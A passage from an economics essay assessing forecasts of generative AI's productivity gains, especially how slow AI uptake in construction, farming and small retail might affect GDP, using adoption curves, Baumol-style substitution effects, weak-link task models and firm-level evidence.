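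In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) also bases his adoption timetable on earlier technologies. Ten years after the launch of a major new workplace technology, between 40 and 50 per cent of workers typically used it. Arnon projects that if AI follows the same path, its contribution to growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade.

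The results in the table are not all comparable, because some measure total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs together) and others measure labour productivity. Gains in labour productivity are usually larger because firms also add equipment. In *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an earlier OECD forecast, a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points in total factor productivity corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity.

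The estimated savings per task are also out of date. Filippucci, Gal and Schief list seven experiments behind such figures in *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, and all of them ended by 2023. Today's models would probably save more on many desk tasks, but that would help little with bricklaying. Some economists also understated the gains by treating time saved as extra output. A worker who needs 40 per cent less time for a task can do 67 per cent more tasks in an hour.

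### One adoption rate for every industry

None of these forecasts uses a separate adoption rate for construction, farming or retail. The OECD's comes closest because it varies exposure by industry, but each of its scenarios applies one adoption path to a whole country.

A single adoption rate for all industries surely overstates adoption in construction, but it can still make the total too low, because the industries that use AI most are also the most exposed. Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size. In one, 60 per cent of the work is exposed and 40 per cent of firms adopt, and in the other both figures are 10 per cent. AI then reaches 12.5 per cent of all work. Multiplying average exposure (35 per cent) by average adoption (25 per cent) gives only 8.8 per cent. A forecaster who corrected the adoption rate for every industry, not just construction, might therefore get a higher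 forecast.

Acemoglu and Arnon use adoption figures based on whether AI pays, not on what firms know. Their 23 per cent comes from the computer vision study with the bakery, which compared the cost of a system with the wages it would save. Aghion and Bunel raised the figure to 50 per cent by assuming that computing costs would keep falling by 22 per cent a year. All of them assume that firms will find out whether AI pays.

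The reason builders don't use AI therefore matters to a forecaster. If AI saves them too little, the 23 per cent already reflects that, and multiplying by construction's low adoption rate would count the same obstacle twice. If they don't know what AI can do, the forecast needs the extra factor. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) doesn't account for ignorance, because firms in its model automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply.

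### What the three industries could add

In the American national accounts, construction produces roughly 4.5 per cent of GDP, retail a little over 6 per cent, and farming, with forestry and fishing, about 1 per cent. Together that is about 12 per cent. If full use of AI cut their costs by 2 per cent, GDP would rise by

12% × 2% = 0.24%

If only 15 per cent of firms used AI, the gain would be about 0.04 per cent. The loss from slow uptake is the difference, 0.2 per cent of GDP, or roughly $60 billion a year in the United States. Gaining that amount over a decade would add only about 0.02 points a year to growth.

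A cost saving of 2 per cent is a reasonable guess for building and farming. Arnon estimates that AI could automate 8.9 per cent of the tasks in building and mining jobs and 9.7 per cent in farming, fishing and forestry. Assuming his labour saving of 25 per cent and Acemoglu's labour share of 57 per cent, the cost of building work would fall by about 1.3 per cent, and savings on office work would add to that.

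Forecasts for retail are much less certain. Arnon puts the exposed share of sales jobs at 60.1 per cent, about twice the Goldman Sachs estimate. If every exposed sales task were worth handing over to AI, costs would fall by up to 8.6 per cent, and retail alone could add about 0.5 per cent to GDP. If only 23 per cent were, costs would fall by 2 per cent.

Most of that gain would go to large chains, which don't fit the explanation that shopkeepers lack knowledge of AI. If small retailers produce a third of retail output, in line with their share of retail workers, then construction, farming and small shops make up less than 8 per cent of GDP. Full use of AI in these sectors would add about 0.15 per cent.

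The share of firms using AI can also overstate or understate the economic gain. It can overstate the gain because the formula treats an adopting firm as one that uses AI on everything it could, whereas most construction firms that use AI say that fewer than half of their staff use it. It can understate the gain because the firms that adopt AI tend to be larger. If the 15 per cent of firms that used AI produced 40 per cent of an industry's output, the economy would get 40 per cent of the gain, provided those firms used it fully.

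### Industries that cannot replace one another

The calculation so far treats an industry's share of the economy as fixed. The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that it changes when productivity grows faster in some industries than in others. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with factory wages, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts anyway, slow industries take a growing share of spending and hold back growth in the whole economy.

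Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. In the simple model that Filippucci and colleagues set out in their appendix, with workers free to change industries, the ratio of spending on a fast-improving industry to spending on a slow one is proportional to

(productivity of the fast industry ÷ productivity of the slow one)^(elasticity − 1)

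If the elasticity is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the slow industry's share grows as it falls behind. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the shares don't change. If it is above 1, the slow industry's share shrinks because enough customers leave.

The table applies this model to an invented case in which the three industries start with 12 per cent of spending and do not improve, while the rest of the economy does. It also shows how much GDP would rise if the three industries' costs were then cut by 2 per cent.

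| Productivity in the rest of the economy | Three industries' share, elasticity 0.5 | Gain from the 2% cut | Three industries' share, elasticity 2 | Gain from the 2% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12% | 0.24% | 12% | 0.24% |
| Up by a tenth | 12.5% | 0.25% | 11% | 0.22% |
| Doubled | 16% | 0.32% | 6% | 0.13% |
| Ten times higher | 30% | 0.60% | 1.3% | 0.03% |

Aghion and Bunel's central forecast is that AI will add about 7 per cent to output in ten years. With gains that small, the drag from slow industries is negligible, whatever the elasticity of substitution. But if productivity in the other industries rose tenfold and the elasticity were 0.5, total output would rise 6.3-fold, compared with 7.6-fold if spending shares stayed fixed. People who expect AI to transform the economy therefore have more reason to worry about slow uptake in industries such as construction than people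 who expect modest gains.

The earlier OECD forecast includes scenarios in which demand is very inelastic and workers and capital cannot move between industries. In these scenarios, slow industries reduce the gain if AI mostly helps finance, software and professional services, but the gain is larger if robots bring AI into manual work. The forecast also includes an effect that raises the gain, because when one industry becomes cheaper, the industries that buy from it save money too. Cheaper building would lower costs for every firm that needs a warehouse, an office or a data centre, so the direct loss of 0.2 per cent somewhat understates the total loss from slow uptake.

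Filippucci and colleagues show in the appendix that preventing workers from moving into slow industries would reduce total output further, even though the move takes them out of industries where output per worker is growing. If they stayed, the fast industries would make more, and prices there would have to fall until customers bought the extra output. If AI does the work of some office staff, the economy gains more when they can retrain as electricians.

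Buyers can replace small shops and small farms more easily than they can replace builders. A customer whose corner shop is slow and expensive can use a supermarket or order online, so slow uptake in small shops mostly moves sales to other sellers. Small farms compete with large farms and imports. Slow uptake in either is therefore unlikely to hold back the economy in the way Baumol described. A house, though, has to be built where people will live, and nearly all the firms that could build it organise the work in much the same way.

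Productivity trends also differ among the three industries. According to Jones and Tonetti, total factor productivity grew by 3.3 per cent a year in American agriculture from 1950 to 2021 and by 1.7 per cent a year in retail from 1987 to 2017, compared with 1.2 per cent a year in private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023. Farm productivity has grown quickly even though farmers may be slow to use chatbots. In construction, output per worker has fallen by about 40 per cent since 1970. If any of the three industries holds back economic growth as AI spreads, it will probably be construction.

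### Weak links inside a firm

Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to the tasks within an industry. They call tasks weak links if output depends on all of them and doing one faster does not make up for the others. An instant estimate does not put a roof on. Suppose that machines did a set of tasks with unlimited productivity, and that those tasks accounted for a share s of costs. Output would be multiplied by

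(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They use 0.3, because a large body of research finds that machines replace labour only to a limited degree. Unlimited automation of software, about 2 per cent of American GDP, would then raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited automation of work worth a third of GDP would raise it by less than a fifth.

If the tasks that AI could automate in building jobs were 8.9 per cent of costs, doing them instantly and at no cost would raise a building firm's output by about 4 per cent. That figure assumes the rest of the firm's work does not change. A self-employed plumber could spend the saved hours fitting pipes, so freeing 8.9 per cent of his time would let him do nearly 10 per cent more work. Weak links may therefore limit output less in one-person firms than in larger ones, where an estimator with spare time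 cannot lay bricks.

Jones and Tonetti calculated how much slower productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. Their results give a rough estimate of what an industry loses when automation stops spreading. American retail would have lost at least half of its productivity growth after 1987, or 0.8 percentage points a year, and agriculture at least 28 per cent of its growth after 1950, or 0.9 points a year. Losing 0.8 points a year in an industry that makes up 6 per cent of GDP lowers national growth by only 0.05 points a year, but after thirty years GDP would be about 1.5 per cent lower.

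These estimates are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each one had been automated in each decade. When they halved the rate of automation this produced, their lower bound for private business on how much faster machines improved than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also describe the paper as preliminary, and they did not study construction separately.

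Their forecast is cautious for the same reason the formula is. If AI continues past patterns, incomes in 2060 will be only 13 per cent higher than if growth stayed at today's pace. If machines everywhere improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would reach nearly 10 per cent a year by 2040. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

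The assumption that tasks cannot easily replace one another is plausible for a given way of building, but weaker over decades, because firms can change the method. For example, a factory that makes whole bathrooms removes some of the site work that used to delay the job.

### A delay or a lower ceiling

Slow uptake could mean that builders will reach the same level of AI use as other firms later, or that they will never reach it. Aghion and Bunel point out that the growth from adoption stops once the whole economy has adopted. Output then stays at a higher level, so the economy loses the gains of the years in between if builders are late, and some output every year if they never catch up.

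Assuming full use brings a gain of 0.24 per cent of GDP a year, uptake that followed the same curve ten years late would lose ten years of that gain, or 2.4 per cent of one year's GDP in total. If uptake stopped at half, the economy would lose 0.12 per cent of GDP every year. After twenty years at that level, the total would match the loss from the delay, and it would keep growing.

A knowledge gap mostly delays adoption. In the logistic curve, it slows adoption but doesn't change the share of people who eventually adopt a technology, as long as people keep hearing about it. Nearly every Iowa farmer eventually planted hybrid corn, and British designers adopted building information modelling (BIM) about eight years after hearing of it. If a technology saves too little to be worth the trouble, fewer people ever adopt it. Dealers' estimates of the land under variable-rate fertiliser fell after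 2021, decades after farmers first learned of the method.

Ignorance can still reduce the long-run gains from AI in two ways. Software firms may decide that builders won't buy and stop making products for them, so there would be no products for builders to learn about. Or AI may keep improving faster than knowledge of it spreads. If each year's models could cut builders' costs by a further 0.2 per cent, builders who stayed ten years behind would raise their productivity as fast as if they had kept up, but their costs would always be about 2 per cent higher than necessary.

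A ten-year forecast that assumes 15 per cent adoption in 2034 gives the same result whether more builders will adopt AI later or adoption has levelled off. The difference would show up only in later decades. By then, AI's effect on research, which Aghion and Bunel leave out of their calculation, may matter far more than its use in building.

### Losses first, gains later

The formula also assumes that a firm saves money once it adopts AI, but American factories that took up AI early did worse at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines two Census Bureau surveys, for 2017 and 2021, with performance data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had total factor productivity 1.33 per cent lower than otherwise similar plants. They also held more half-finished stock,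 bought more robots and cut jobs.

McElheran and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of AI from differences between the plants that adopt it and those that don't. They compared plants according to whether a shortage of AI expertise had hindered adoption, and estimated a loss of roughly 44 per cent. They do not think that figure is typical, because it applies to plants that would use AI only if they had the expertise. Closing a knowledge gap would lead these plants to adopt AI, so early losses could be larger among newly taught firms than among the first adopters.

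Older plants accounted for much of the loss. About half of their fall in productivity was associated with dropping structured management practices that had served them well. Their problem was at least partly a loss of old know-how, which a course on AI would not prevent and might even encourage. A building firm could make the same mistake if it let a program produce its estimates and stopped comparing them with finished jobs.

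The early AI users that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2 per cent more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater use went with 0.8 per cent growth in employment over four years, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5 per cent. Because these figures leave out firms that closed, they overstate what a firm can expect when it starts using AI. In companies with several plants, the plants without AI also seemed to benefit from those that had it, but a building firm with one site has no other plant to make up for its losses.

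Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, used data from 2013 to 2024 to compare Irish firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. On average, the gains from adoption were small, arrived late and did not last. They were larger, quicker and more lasting in firms that used AI to automate workflows or for a specific purpose, particularly marketing, business administration and computer security.

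Builders and shopkeepers do marketing and administration too, so the Irish result supports teaching them particular uses of AI over encouraging them to adopt it in general. The evidence is weaker than a trial would provide, because firms that can name a purpose for AI may also be better run in ways that matching does not capture. Most of the data in both studies also predate cheap chatbots, which are easier to try than machine vision. A roofer whose chatbot drafts a bad letter loses a few minutes, while a factory has to rearrange its production line to install machine vision.

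Because of the early losses, faster adoption can briefly lower measured productivity. If adopting AI reduced a firm's productivity by 1.3 per cent at first, and 15 per cent of firms in the three industries adopted it at once, GDP would fall by about 0.02 per cent before any gain appeared. Slow uptake delays both the loss and the gains.

### Did firms do what they planned?

Forecasters can check the first few months of an AI adoption forecast against firms' own plans. The Census Bureau asks American employers whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve, compared the answers with later use. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June a similar share was using it.

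The next forecast was a little too high. More than 20 per cent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, but the bureau's count for December 2025 to May 2026 stayed between 17 and 20 per cent. Both figures come from the bureau's newer, broader question, so the change of wording does not explain the shortfall.

Allen compares plans with outcomes only for all firms together, so these figures don't show whether small firms kept to their plans. Between December and May, the bureau's counts of actual use rose clearly only for firms with at least 20 staff. The bureau counts each firm once, and about 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees. A shortfall in the total therefore probably came largely from small firms, which dominate building.

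A forecast of the total number of firms using AI can be accurate even if many firms' individual plans turn out wrong. If three firms in a hundred planned to use AI and did not, while another three used it without having planned to, the total would still match. The bureau could check for this by comparing each firm's plans with its later answers, since each firm gets the survey four or five times a year. About one in ten respondents doesn't know whether the firm uses AI, which would limit the precision of this check.

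Plans for six months ahead are also easier to get right than the ten-year paths in the forecasts. To reach the OECD's fast scenario, construction would have to go from under 10 per cent of firms using AI for anything in early 2026 to about 60 per cent using it regularly in core work by 2034. Farm dealers' plans for just three years ahead have already proved far too optimistic.
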